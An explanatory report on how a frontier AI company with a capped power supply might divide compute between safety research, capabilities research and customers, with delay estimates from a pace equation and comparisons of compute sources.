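# Dividing a fixed power supply between automated alignment research and capabilities research

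## What is being divided, and when does electricity fix its size?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems run them in data centres full of specialised chips, which use large amounts of electricity. The industry calls the chips' processing work compute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, use the same kinds of chips to answer customers' questions, to train stronger models and to check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. While a chip is being used for one of these jobs, it is unavailable for the others.

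Human researchers need chips only for their experiments. AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) now do a growing part of the research, and they also need chips to run. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend, therefore competes for chips with research that makes the same systems more capable. This competition is mild while a company can buy more compute. Once its electricity supply has reached a ceiling, every chip it assigns to alignment research has to be taken from other work.

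### The uses of compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable systems, as a business with three uses for its compute. Serving customers means running finished models (inference) to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capabilities research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. The three shares add up to one, so each percentage point added to safety research must come from the other two uses.

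Real accounts need more categories than that. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish statements of how they used their chips, and it adds categories for monitoring and idle capacity. Monitoring means running models that watch for misuse or unsafe actions. It grows with the amount of activity to watch, so it belongs with operating costs rather than research. Idle capacity covers downtime, new racks not yet in use, and spare machines kept for breakdowns.

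In their made-up example of a company that does nothing to slow its progress, capabilities research takes 64 percent of all compute, customers 21 percent and idle chips 7 percent. Safeguard models and research with minimal effect on capabilities take 4 percent each. Two of the customers' 21 points also contribute to capabilities research, because the company later trains on that traffic. Actual disclosures are new and partial. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic made compute allocation one of three things it reports. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one sample week of July 2026.

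A research agent uses the power supply in two ways. It needs inference to read and write, which occupies chips for as long as it works. It also launches experiments on other chips, such as training a small model and then testing how it responds to harmful requests. A human researcher uses the supply only for experiments. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log both uses and link each agent's record with those of the jobs it started, in both directions. Without those links, an outsider would see a lot of internal inference but could not tell what research it served.

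The first demand on the supply is no longer small. Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic also screened every action before an agent carried it out, so monitoring is a third demand. The screening made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000.

When the power supply is fixed, giving more power to agents leaves less for experiments. Suppose a safety team has 50 megawatts (MW) of chips and runs its agents on 20 MW, leaving 30 MW for experiments. If it doubles the number of agents, they use 40 MW and leave 10 MW for experiments. The team then has twice as many agents proposing tests but a third of the capacity to run them.

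### From megawatts to chip-hours

A data centre's capacity in megawatts is the maximum rate at which it can draw energy. Cooling and electrical losses take some of this, and the servers get the rest. Dividing the servers' power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the memory and networking around it, gives the number of chips the site can run. Multiplying the number of chips by their hours of use gives chip-hours. Because an old chip does less in an hour than a new one, analysts convert the total to a standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022.

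Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's power capacity into chips. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts (GW), or 1,900 MW, of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of them to estimate that this was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a figure it calls tentative. That is roughly 895 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1,000 MW would supply about 21.5 million H100-hours in a day of uninterrupted running.

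The result depends on how chips are compared. Epoch AI compares them by peak arithmetic speed, but real jobs rarely reach that peak, and the shortfall varies from job to job. For this reason, Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish their conversion ratios.

Compute per megawatt also rises as chips improve. By Epoch AI's rounded figures, OpenAI had about 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2023, 670 a year later and 895 at the end of 2025. The capacity it added during 2025 averaged about 1,000 per megawatt, roughly 50 percent more than its whole fleet at the start of that year. Fifty megawatts of the newer equipment would therefore equal about 50,000 H100s, and the same amount of the older equipment about 33,000. A company could give its safety researchers 5 percent of its electricity but much less than 5 percent of its compute by assigning them older chips. Measuring shares in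 chip-hours, converted to one standard chip, avoids this problem.

### Money, chips and power

A shortage of money, chips or electricity can limit a company's compute, and the company's options depend on which is short. A company short of money can raise prices, sell shares or cut other spending, so extra safety compute competes with salaries and rent as much as with training runs. When factories cannot make enough processors or memory, a company waits for deliveries or outbids other buyers. Its old chips keep working in the meantime, so every delivery adds to its total compute.

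A power cap is a limit on the electricity available to a company's or a country's data centres that spending more money cannot raise within the period in question. When the whole supply is in use, the company can turn on a new chip only by switching another off. It then chooses chips by how much they compute per megawatt, and replaces some that still work with more efficient ones.

That replacement lets total compute rise slowly. If a capped company each year replaced the chips behind a quarter of its power, and the new ones did 50 percent more computation per megawatt, its compute would grow by 12.5 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and Gan's model, which has no power cap, assumes a doubling every six months. The compute provided by a constant safety share would take almost six years to double at the capped company's rate, compared with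 six months in Gan's model.

An uncapped company can promise its safety researchers part of next quarter's deliveries without taking compute from anyone else. A capped company has only the gain from replacement to hand out, but that can still matter to a small team. If one year's replacement raised total compute by 12.5 percent and the company gave the whole gain to a safety team that had 5 percent of the original total, that team's compute would more than triple. Everyone else would keep what they had and forgo a year's growth.

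### How far power binds in late 2026

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its prospectus shows in unusual detail what limits a frontier company. Money does not seem to be the limit from one quarter to the next. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash on 30 June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so the cash would have paid for about five years of compute at that rate. Its longer-run position is less comfortable, because it has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, by Forlini's count. The other estimates in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* use different counting methods and range from $518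 billion to $807 billion.

Most signs of trouble with electricity come from building projects. In September 2026 the cloud company Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a party's control, over a New Mexico campus that was to provide computing power for OpenAI. Opposition from environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated the search for power there, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. Anthropic told investors that New York had paused state permits for large new sites and that Texas can curtail or disconnect large electricity users in a crisis, according to SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*, a Czech account of the prospectus. Some of Anthropic's contracted capacity relies on gas plants beside the data centres, and turbines for such plants are scarce.

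On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate electricity trade in the United States, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users (IBTimes UK). Companies have to commit to power for much longer than to chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. In *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Is Coming. Where's The Juice?*, the energy commentator Bryce considers securing electricity and gas the company's biggest risk.

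The case is weaker than the number of items makes it seem. A prospectus lists whatever might go wrong, and most of these items concern sites that companies hope to open later. They are good evidence that power slows growth, but they don't show that any company has reached a limit on its power. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026.

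Companies could also still rent chips that already had power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from Elon Musk's company xAI, a direct competitor. It also rented part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year for the two. According to Forlini, by October Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, xAI's parent, covered up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. A company that can do this does not strictly have a power cap, even if it has trouble with its own sites. A national power cap is harder to escape by renting within the country, because any chips one company gains are chips another can no longer use.

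Chips may also be a tighter limit than electricity. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour (an hour's use of one AI chip) rose by about 30 percent in a tight market in early 2026, and it names OpenAI and Anthropic as the likely cause. If the two companies kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their combined share would rise from about 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry could make and finance chips.

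None of this cleanly separates a shortage of chips from a shortage of power. The price of a GPU-hour covers the chip, the building and the electricity, so it rises whichever is scarce. Chips waiting in storage for a powered building would be better evidence of a power shortage. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, against cumulative sales of 20 million, but it assumed the delay between sale and use rather than measuring it. The one company whose delay it reports, the cloud provider CoreWeave, cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025, so it does not appear to have been waiting for electricity.

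A strict power cap is therefore a scenario, and it is most realistic over short periods. Gan, citing the prospectus, notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the chips start running, so for the next few months a company has roughly the megawatts it arranged long ago. A government could also create a cap by limiting grid connections or permits across a whole country.

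### A company with 1,000 MW

An example company has 1,000 MW for its working chips, after setting aside power for monitoring and idle machines, and cannot get more. It gives 500 MW to capabilities research, 50 MW to safety research and 450 MW to customers. The total is realistic, at a little over half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The shares are Gan's starting assumptions, not measurements. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers made up no more than 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, well below the 45 percent assumed here.

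| Use | Power | Share of all compute | H100-equivalents | H100-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 500 MW | 50% | 447,000 | 10.7 million |
| Safety research | 50 MW | 5% | 45,000 | 1.1 million |
| Serving customers | 450 MW | 45% | 403,000 | 9.7 million |
| Total | 1,000 MW | 100% | 895,000 | 21.5 million |

The chip figures are based on Epoch AI's ratio for OpenAI and the assumption that each use has the same mix of old and new chips. Safety's 50 MW is 5 percent of all compute and about 9 percent of the 550 MW for research.

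The example also assumes that any chip can do any job. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Gan, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and Forlini describes the software Anthropic uses to assign work to chips from four makers across several clouds. But Anthropic also warns investors that it may be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change, so some moves between uses would waste compute.

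Doubling the safety team's compute takes another 50 MW. That is a tenth of the power allocated to capabilities research, or a ninth of the power allocated to serving customers. However, cutting research compute by a tenth does not slow research by a tenth.

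## How much does capabilities progress slow when power goes to safety research?

If capabilities research loses a tenth of its compute, it slows by about 5 percent under Gan's assumptions. The slowdown is less than proportional because a team with fewer chips can drop its least promising experiments first and duplicates less work. The delay in months depends on the length of the development period and on whether the company's total compute is still growing. A power cap nearly stops that growth, so the same safety share causes a longer delay.

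### The pace equation

Gan models the stretch of development between two milestones. It begins with an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 in between. Its speed at any moment is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's total compute and x is the fraction it gives to capabilities research, so capabilities research gets xK. The equation includes φ(F), the research ability of the company's best model, because stronger models do research faster. Gan assumes this ability grows tenfold between the milestones. The exponent ε is the compute elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by one percent. Gan sets it at one half, so research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

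At full speed, the company keeps half of its compute in capabilities research and takes 18 months to get from one milestone to the other. The 18 months is an example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that expresses high uncertainty about the speed of progress.

The example company with 1,000 MW starts with 500 MW in capabilities research. If it moves 100 MW of that to safety research, the safety share rises from 5 to 15 percent of all compute, and capabilities research keeps 80 percent of its compute. The square root of 0.8 is 0.894, so capabilities research runs at about 89 percent of its former pace. If total compute stays flat, every stage takes 1/0.894 times as long, and the 18 months become 20.1.

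The calculation is different if compute doubles every six months. Research capacity, meaning compute raised to the power of one half, then doubles every twelve months. Gan measures progress by the capacity a company has accumulated since the start, because reaching a given capability always takes the same accumulated amount. The slowed company finishes in month t, when

2^(t/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) / 0.894

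The right-hand side is 2.04, so t is about 19.3 months. Moving the same 100 MW to safety research delays capabilities progress by 2.1 months if compute is flat and by 1.3 months if compute is growing.

With an elasticity of 1, research would slow in proportion to its compute, so the pace would fall to 80 percent and the flat-compute period would last 22.5 months. Gan also tests an elasticity of 0.3. The table shows how much moving 100 of the 500 MW would slow research at each value, starting from an 18-month period at full speed.

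| Compute elasticity | Pace just after the move | Delay with flat compute | Delay when compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 0.5 (Gan's assumption) | 89% | 2.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 1 | 80% | 4.5 months | 1.7 months |

### Why growth shortens the delay

In Gan's own comparison, which uses a larger cut, a company that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months late if compute doubles every six months and 7.5 months late if compute does not grow.

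Growth in compute reduces the delay because a slowed company reaches each stage later, when it has more chips. In the 100 MW example, the slowed company finishes in month 19.3, when its total compute is 16 percent larger than in month 18, when the full-speed company finishes. Capabilities research gets 80 percent of that larger total, so it finishes with about 93 percent of the compute that the full-speed company had at the same stage, up from 80 percent at the start. A capped company gets no new chips, so its capabilities research runs on 80 percent of the full-speed compute throughout.

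Compute growth also limits how large the delay can become. When compute doubles every six months, it grows by a quarter in 1.9 months, which is enough to replace the fifth taken from capabilities research. From then on, the slowed company has the research compute it would have had 1.9 months earlier at full speed, so it can't fall further behind than that, whatever the elasticity. This is why the last column of the table varies so little. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, applies the same reasoning to a one-year delay. If compute quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only 12.5 percent of its compute, rather than 50 percent, to match what a full-speed company was using for research a year earlier.

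The delay has no such limit when compute is flat, so it keeps growing with the length of the development period. Gan finds that with growing compute, each percentage point of total compute taken from research delays the finish by 0.11 months if the period is 18 months long and 0.15 months if it is 36. With flat compute, the same equation gives 0.18 and 0.36 months. The delay is shorter if capabilities research starts with a larger share of compute. Gan cites an estimate that Anthropic put about 60 percent of its 2025 compute spending into research and development. With flat compute, the 100 MW transfer would delay a company with 600 of its 1,000 MW in capabilities research by 1.7 months, compared with 2.1 months for one that started with 500 MW.

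The gap between American and Chinese developers gives a rough check on the case where supply is growing. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. Halving compute would then delay progress by about three months and losing a fifth of it by about one, which is close to Gan's 4.1 and 1.3 months. IFP based its estimate on how capabilities scaled with compute when compute was growing fast, so it doesn't cover a company whose supply has stopped growing, and there is no record of a frontier company in that position.

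No evidence shows whether Gan's equation holds for much deeper cuts. AI Futures Project considers a rule that would leave 5 percent of compute for capabilities research, and assumes that required safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent. In the equation, cutting the research share from 50 to 10 percent lengthens the 18 months to about 28 if compute grows and about 40 if it stays flat. A single elasticity is unlikely to hold over such a wide range, because a company that loses four fifths of its research compute would have to give up promising experiments along with marginal ones.

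Most of the delay comes early, because research is slowest at the start, when the company's models are weakest. The first half of the capability gain takes about three quarters of all the research capacity. With growing compute, about 1.2 of the 1.3 months of delay come before the halfway point. With flat compute, about half a month of the 2.1 months comes in the second half. AI Futures Project criticises constant shares because they put most of the delay early, and it considers extra time more valuable later, when AI systems are both more dangerous and more useful for alignment.

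### What the cap itself costs

Both columns of the table start from 18 months because φ was chosen separately for each case to make full speed take that long. This makes the delays from a safety share comparable, but it leaves out the delay from the power cap itself. Suppose a company expects its compute to keep doubling every six months but reaches a power cap on the first day of the period. If φ stays as Gan fitted it to growing compute, the company needs about 32 months at full speed, so the cap adds almost 14 months. Moving 100 MW to safety research then adds another 3.7 months.

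Gains in chip efficiency put real companies between the two cases, but a company with capped power is much nearer to the flat one. In the earlier example, replacing a quarter of the chips each year raised total compute by 12.5 percent a year. At that rate, again assuming the period takes 18 months at full speed, moving 100 MW to safety research lengthens it to 20.0 months, compared with 20.1 months without growth. The delay would come close to 1.3 months only if chip efficiency improved much faster or companies replaced their chips much sooner.

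Better AI researchers might make up for the chips lost to safety research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe progress as self-sustaining when AI systems keep accelerating it without growth in staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Using historical data, they calculate that progress would be self-sustaining only if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

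Since coding agents appeared, each point has been worth about 9 percent. That figure is based on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. If these numbers hold, a capped company could not keep accelerating through better software alone. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

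A cap could slow capabilities progress further if better algorithms only help in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Once efficiency exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute. A capped company could still use more compute by training for longer, but moving 100 MW to safety research would make each such run take 25 percent longer. Researchers may also have favoured large-scale methods because compute was growing quickly. A company with a fixed supply would have more reason to look for methods that work well at its present scale.

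### How large is the elasticity?

Gan assumes an elasticity of one half without estimating it. Cunningham and colleagues offer an indirect way to estimate it from company spending. A company that gets the most research for its money divides spending between salaries and chips so that an extra dollar on either buys the same amount of research. If doubling every input also doubles research effort, the percentage gain in effort from one percent more of an input equals that input's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. That leaves at most two thirds for compute, so one percent more compute would raise effort by at most about 0.67 percent.

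The pace of discovery rises more slowly than effort because teams working at the same time often repeat each other's work. Economists represent this by raising effort to a power no greater than 1. Gan assumes that a 0.67 percent rise in effort speeds up research by 0.5 percent, which implies a power of 0.75. But 0.75 is only one value that fits the data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. This could result from heavy duplication, or from light duplication if ideas become harder to find more quickly.

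The spending method also assumes that companies know how productive their chips are. If they misjudge this, their budgets reflect their beliefs rather than the chips' actual productivity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives another reason that history is a poor guide. Compute was growing rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress that analysts credit to research effort may have come from larger training runs and experiments.

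Other studies estimate how easily researchers can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. In the paper's basic model, a one percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. A response that large means that compute and researchers are easy to substitute, so a company that lost chips could recover much of the loss by hiring people to design better experiments.

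Their other model, which counts experiments close to the size of the company's best model, gives the opposite answer. These experiments need more compute as models grow. The estimated response is then slightly below zero, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that companies can use researchers and experiments only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. This version would also weaken the benefit of growth in Gan's equation, because a company that doubles both its research compute and its largest training run can still run only the same number of full-size experiments.

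The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no direct measurements of research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research compute and final training runs took 10 percent. The two estimates may define research differently, but a gap that wide could change the result. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

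### Does automation raise it?

AI agents run on the same chips as the experiments they launch, so a cut in compute reduces research labour too. Suppose the 500 MW for capabilities research is split into 200 MW for agents and 300 MW for experiments. Cutting both by a fifth leaves 160 MW for agents and 240 MW for experiments. How well agents can substitute for experiments no longer matters much, because both have shrunk by the same proportion.

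In a fully automated operation, one percent more compute therefore adds one percent more effort, and only duplication keeps the elasticity below 1. With the illustrative exponent of 0.75, automation would raise the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 and the flat-compute delay from 2.1 months to 3.3. With no duplication, the delay would be the 4.5 months in the table. If compute kept doubling, the delay would stay below 1.9 months in every case, so automation affects the delay much more for a company under a power cap.

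Companies are still some way from full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. In such a model, the human tasks hold back the whole effort, so adding agents speeds up research less than their number implies, and losing some slows it less too. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which would push the elasticity the other way.

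Companies publish so little about their spending that it is hard to tell how far automation has already raised the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research budgets that goes to running agents, and they assume it is still low compared with salaries and experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't give the share itself, which can't have been above 1 percent at the start.

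Companies under a cap would also look for ways to need less compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several, including better predictions from small experiments and software that runs experiments with less compute. Some algorithmic progress may need no experiments. So if safety research took 100 MW for several years, capabilities progress could slow less in the later years than in the first few months.

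Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress or, more simply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the compute. Until companies do this, one half is a reasonable estimate for research that still depends heavily on people, and it will probably rise as agents take over. For the example company under a cap, moving 100 MW would likely delay capabilities research by two to four and a half months over an 18-month period. The upper end requires both full automation and no duplicated work.

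### Compute that companies bought years ago

A reasonable objection is that a power cap changes little, because companies already work with a fixed amount of compute in the short run. Large data centres take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at four to five years for Hyperion, a planned Meta site of more than 1.5 GW, and at about two years for a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas. Major upgrades to chip factories also take about two years.

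Companies that order too little capacity cannot quickly make up the shortfall. Several frontier companies told Albergotti that they might not have secured enough energy, chips or data-centre leases (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In the short term, a company with too little capacity has to take compute for safety research from other uses, even if it has not reached its electricity limit.

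The objection is right about a single month, but over a longer period a company with a fixed delivery schedule still receives more compute each quarter. Gan's model already assumes that the company cannot choose how fast its compute grows, and the growth still shortens the delay. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026. Gan treats this as a fast case, and spending only approximates the number of chips, but Anthropic's supply still grew under its existing commitments.

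A cap removes those later deliveries. After the example company moves 100 MW to safety research, its capabilities research has 400 MW and needs 25 percent more compute to get back to where it was. If total compute doubles every six months, this takes less than two months. If compute grows only 12.5 percent a year, from replacing chips, it takes almost two years, longer than the 18-month period.

Gan's delays apply only if the chips come from capabilities research. Taking chips from customers instead would not change the compute for capabilities research or any date in the model.

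## Must the compute come from capabilities research?

The example company needs 50 MW to double its safety team's compute, and it could look for that power outside capabilities research. The largest alternative is the compute that serves customers. The company may also have smaller sources in idle chips, hours when customer demand is low, machines it could rent from other firms, and old hardware. Under a power cap, some of these smaller sources would take more from other work than they first appear to.

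### Idle chips, quiet hours and rented machines

Dean and Larsen's made-up company leaves 7 percent of its compute idle. In the same proportions, the example company would have about 79 MW of idle capacity on top of its 1,000 MW. If the safety team recovered a quarter of that, it would gain 20 MW, or 40 percent more power. It could not recover much more, because most idle machines are spares or not ready to run. Spare machines that are off draw no electricity, so turning them on helps a company with a fixed power supply only if it has kept power in reserve for them.

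Customers' quiet hours could yield more. A company needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some sit idle at other times. If customers used 80 percent of their 450 MW on average, 90 MW would be left, nearly twice the safety team's present power. Jobs that can stop and restart, such as large batches of automated tests, suit these hours. This source works whether the cap applies to one company or a whole grid, because the company already has the power.

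Companies have probably used much of their idle compute already. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says customer demand consistently exceeds what it can supply. A company in that position has few hours of low demand and can use them for any kind of research.

Anthropic pledged in February to reduce its power use when demand on the grid peaks, IBTimes UK reports. If a grid-wide cap limits power use only at those peaks, electricity is available at other times for work that can wait. Safety researchers could use it, but if they relied on it alone, their work would be the first to stop when power ran short.

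A company with a fixed power supply can still get more compute by renting chips that run on someone else's power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier groups inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It thinks smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

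Renting compute is expensive. Anthropic's deal for xAI's Memphis data centres works out at up to $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. At that price, the 45,000 H100-equivalents that would double the example safety team would cost up to $2.25 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion.

If a power cap covers a whole grid, the effect of renting compute on capabilities research depends on who gives up the power. If 50 MW comes from an advertising system, no frontier company slows down, but if it comes from a rival developer's research compute, the rival slows down instead. Only renting chips on another grid would avoid the cap altogether.

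The company could also give the power from any of these sources to capabilities research. Suppose it finds 50 MW of idle or rented compute. Under the pace equation, adding this to the 500 MW already in capabilities research would speed that research up by about 5 percent and end the 18-month period 0.8 months sooner. If safety researchers get the 50 MW instead, capabilities research keeps its present pace but misses that speedup. Whether this counts as slowing capabilities research depends on whether we compare it with its present pace or the pace it could have reached.

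### Old chips under a power cap

Without a power cap, a company can give its old chips to the safety team whenever new ones arrive, and no other team loses compute. *Nvidia, AMD, Amkor, Arista @ UBS Tech Conference*, a commentary on the chip industry, argues that research teams can absorb almost any amount of old hardware because every lab has more experiments to run than money for new chips. Software also extends the chips' useful lives. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro made this point about Nvidia's A100, then five years old. They were responding to the investor Michael Burry, who had accused big technology companies of exaggerating how long their chips last.

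Under a power cap, running old chips leaves less electricity for newer chips, which do more computing per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, a safety team that needs 25,000 H100-equivalents would use 50 MW on equipment like OpenAI's at the end of 2023, but 25 MW on the equipment OpenAI added in 2025. The company saves the price of new chips by keeping the old ones, but gives up another 25,000 H100-equivalents it could have run on the other 25 MW. Keeping the old chips takes little compute from other work only while new chips are scarcer than power.

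A company under a strict power cap should therefore retire chips that still work, but there is little evidence that companies do so. NVIDIA argues in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that a data centre with a fixed power budget earns revenue that depends on how much it computes per watt, but NVIDIA has an interest in the argument because it sells the replacement chips. The conference commentary also suggests that companies would replace old chips to free power for new ones, and notes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, answered a question about cloud capacity in terms of power rather than chips.

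WhiteFiber, a data-centre company, disagrees. IBM and Google still rent out Nvidia's P100, a chip from 2016, and WhiteFiber argues that they would have removed it if it wasted valuable megawatts. All of these arguments are about what would be profitable, and none includes an example of a data centre that scrapped working chips to free power. The P100's continued use suggests that power at IBM and Google is not yet scarce enough to justify removing it, or that the remaining P100s use too little power to matter.

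### Customers or capabilities research?

The two large sources of compute are customers and capabilities research. Gan compares how much taking compute from each reduces risk per unit of service that customers lose. In the model, a regulator tries to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI before the 18-month period ends. Gan limits the service the regulator can take from customers to 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. The value of the service rises with the square root of compute, so customers who keep 81 percent of their compute keep 90 percent of the value.

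If the compute comes from customers' share, capabilities research keeps its 500 MW and every new model arrives on its original date, but customers lose some service immediately. The limit allows their power to fall from 450 MW to 352 MW, because the square root of 352/450 is about 0.885. Safety research then gets 148 MW, or 14.8 percent of all compute. Capabilities research might still slow a little, because companies also train their models on customers' traffic.

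When capabilities research supplies the compute, customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the compute that capabilities research will no longer need once the period ends. Safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability, but models already in use can also cause harm for longer at each level. Gan assumes that half of the risk grows with time in this way and the other half comes from each gain in capability, however long it takes.

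Gan measures risk by adding up the monthly chances of a catastrophe. The table shows what another 10 MW for safety would do after customers have given up 98 MW.

| Source of the next 10 MW | Risk removed | Services lost (index) | Risk removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
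| Capabilities research, if customers can later use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the 10 MW from capabilities research removes 25 percent more risk than taking it from customers, because the extra time for learning outweighs the longer exposure. Taking it from customers would remove more risk if safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

The services lost depend on how much compute customers get after the period ends. Capabilities research then stops in Gan's model, and customers could go from 352 MW to as much as 950 MW, with safety research keeping 50 MW. This would raise the value of their service by 64 percent, so they would lose a lot with every month of delay. If they could use no more than the original 450 MW, the gain would be 13 percent and they would lose much less. The two sources are equally good when the gain is 34 percent, which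 happens when customers use 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends. If customers use less than that, capabilities research is the better source, and if they use more, it is better to take the compute from customers.

### What a power cap does to the break-even share

Gan's figures assume that compute grows fast, but slower growth barely changes the break-even share. Varying compute growth, the length of the period or the assumed sources of risk leaves it between 58.9 and 67.3 percent. With flat compute, the same equations give about 69 percent. In that case, each 10 MW taken from capabilities research causes a longer delay, but the postponed services are smaller because compute has not grown. The loss relative to taking compute from customers hardly changes, while the extra time for safety research makes capabilities research a slightly better source.

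A cap matters more for how much compute customers could use afterwards. In Gan's model, total compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so customers whose share rose from 45 to 95 percent would have to find uses for 17 times as much compute as they had at the start. A capped company would offer them only about twice as much. Customers who had faced shortages for 18 months could probably use that, so taking the compute from them would be the better choice under Gan's other assumptions.

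The table shows that those other assumptions can change the answer. Above 95 percent, capabilities research is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers could use, because safety research keeps the remaining 5 percent.

| Change to Gan's assumptions | Break-even customer share |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Compute elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 98% |
| Compute elasticity of 1 | 41% |
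| Capabilities research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97% |
| Capabilities research starts with 35% of compute | 47% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 116% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 107% |

As AI agents do more of the research, the elasticity rises and the break-even share falls, which strengthens the case for taking compute from customers. Gan finds that once the elasticity exceeds 0.85, customers should supply the compute even if they could use none of the compute that capabilities research later frees.

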